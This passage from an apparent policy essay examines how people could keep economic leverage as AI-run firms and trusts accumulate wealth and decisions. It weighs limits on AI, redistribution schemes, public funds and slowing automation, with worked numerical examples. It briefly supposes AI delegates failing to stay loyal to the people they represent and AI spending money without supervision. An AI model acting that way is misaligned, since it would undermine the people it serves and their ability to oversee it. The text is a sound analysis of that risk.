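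Kulveit and colleagues propose broader limits, including human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI's role in markets. Higher taxes on revenue from AI could pay for people to keep taking part in important areas of work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries have a similar incentive to avoid the limits. If two economies started at the same size and the one without the limits grew 2 percentage points faster each year, it would be twice as large as the other after about 35 years.

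They therefore also want to strengthen human influence directly. AI delegates could represent people in negotiations too fast or complex for them to follow, though this would help only if the delegates stayed loyal to the people they represented. Laws, court decisions and scientific results could also be required to stay simple enough for people to understand without AI.

Better statistics would help governments decide when to act. Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of national output counted separately from labour's and capital's. They also suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures could show that people were losing control even if the Gini coefficient stayed the same.

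| Policy | Effect on distribution | Effect on people's leverage | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Reduces poverty, and narrows income gaps if it is large | None, or a loss if people come to depend on the state | The state keeps paying people it does not need |
| Job guarantee | Spreads wages | Small if machines can do the same work | The state keeps paying for the jobs |
| Progressive tax on capital and inheritance | Narrows gaps in wealth | Depends on whether people receive capital or cash | Countries cooperate to stop capital flight |
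| Flat tax on spending with equal payments | Narrows gaps in spending, but capital still concentrates | Little | The state returns the revenue |
| Public wealth fund | Spreads dividends | Belongs to whoever votes the shares | The fund stays honest and independent |
| Shares that people own and vote | Spreads wealth and income | Substantial if shareholders can organise | Courts protect owners, and directors can overrule AI |
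| Tools that keep people useful | Supports wages, but may widen gaps between workers | Substantial while it lasts | People can still add something to AI's work |
| Limits on AI ownership and decisions | None by themselves | Keep people in key roles | Companies cannot easily evade them, and rivals adopt them too |
| Faster, less corrupt democratic institutions | Help voters win redistribution | Strengthen votes | Officials and machines carry out the result |

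### Where the remedies conflict

A flat tax on spending could reduce inequality among people and still speed up the decline of the human share of wealth. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the AI-run trust, that trusts reinvest all of a 20 percent return while people spend half of theirs. If each side instead starts with half of all wealth, people hold 30 percent after ten years.

Suppose the government imposes a 50 percent tax on purchases. To keep buying the same goods, people have to save less, and their wealth grows by 5 percent a year instead of 10. If the government spends the revenue on services from AI-run firms, people hold 21 percent of all wealth after ten years. If it returns the revenue to people and they save it, they still hold 30 percent. The trusts pay no tax in either case because they buy nothing for consumption. A yearly tax of about 8 percent on the trusts' wealth,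 with the revenue spent on public services, would keep people's share at half.

Drago and Laine expect tools that help workers use AI to make the most talented people much more productive. This would give states a reason to invest in people, but it could also increase income inequality, so they conclude that redistribution would become more important.

Redistribution on that scale needs a powerful state. A government that could tax all capital, own half of every AI company and pay everyone's income would give more power to any group that seized it. Drago and Laine make a similar objection to putting AI under one national or international authority. They point to the Soviet Union, where the state was supposed to take control temporarily and then wither away, but Stalin inherited its powers. O'Neill and colleagues are more optimistic about public control, and suggest nationalising AI development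 or creating an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

Dividing public ownership among several institutions might reduce the danger. If a single fund has a 2 percent chance each year of falling under the control of a small group, the chance that this happens within 35 years is about 50 percent. With ten independent funds that are each equally vulnerable, the chance that all ten fall under such control in that time is about one in a thousand. However, funds under the same government would not be fully independent, and a fund with a tenth of the shares would have less influence over the companies it owned.

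Slowing automation helps people keep their leverage by keeping them necessary for longer, but it also delays the benefits. Suppose automation could raise a poor person's income from $1,000 to $10,000 a year, but only if people keep enough leverage to claim a share, and that they have a 50 percent chance of doing so without a delay. The expected gain over the next 50 years is 0.5 × 50 × $9,000, or $225,000. A five-year delay leaves only 45 years of gains, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of keeping enough leverage above 55.6 percent.

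That calculation treats a dollar today and a dollar in 50 years as equally valuable. Someone who needs medicine now may not live to see the later gains, so a delay could be good for poor people on average even though some of them would die because of it. Rich countries could prevent some of those deaths by sending money and medicine during the delay, when their governments would still depend on voters who work.
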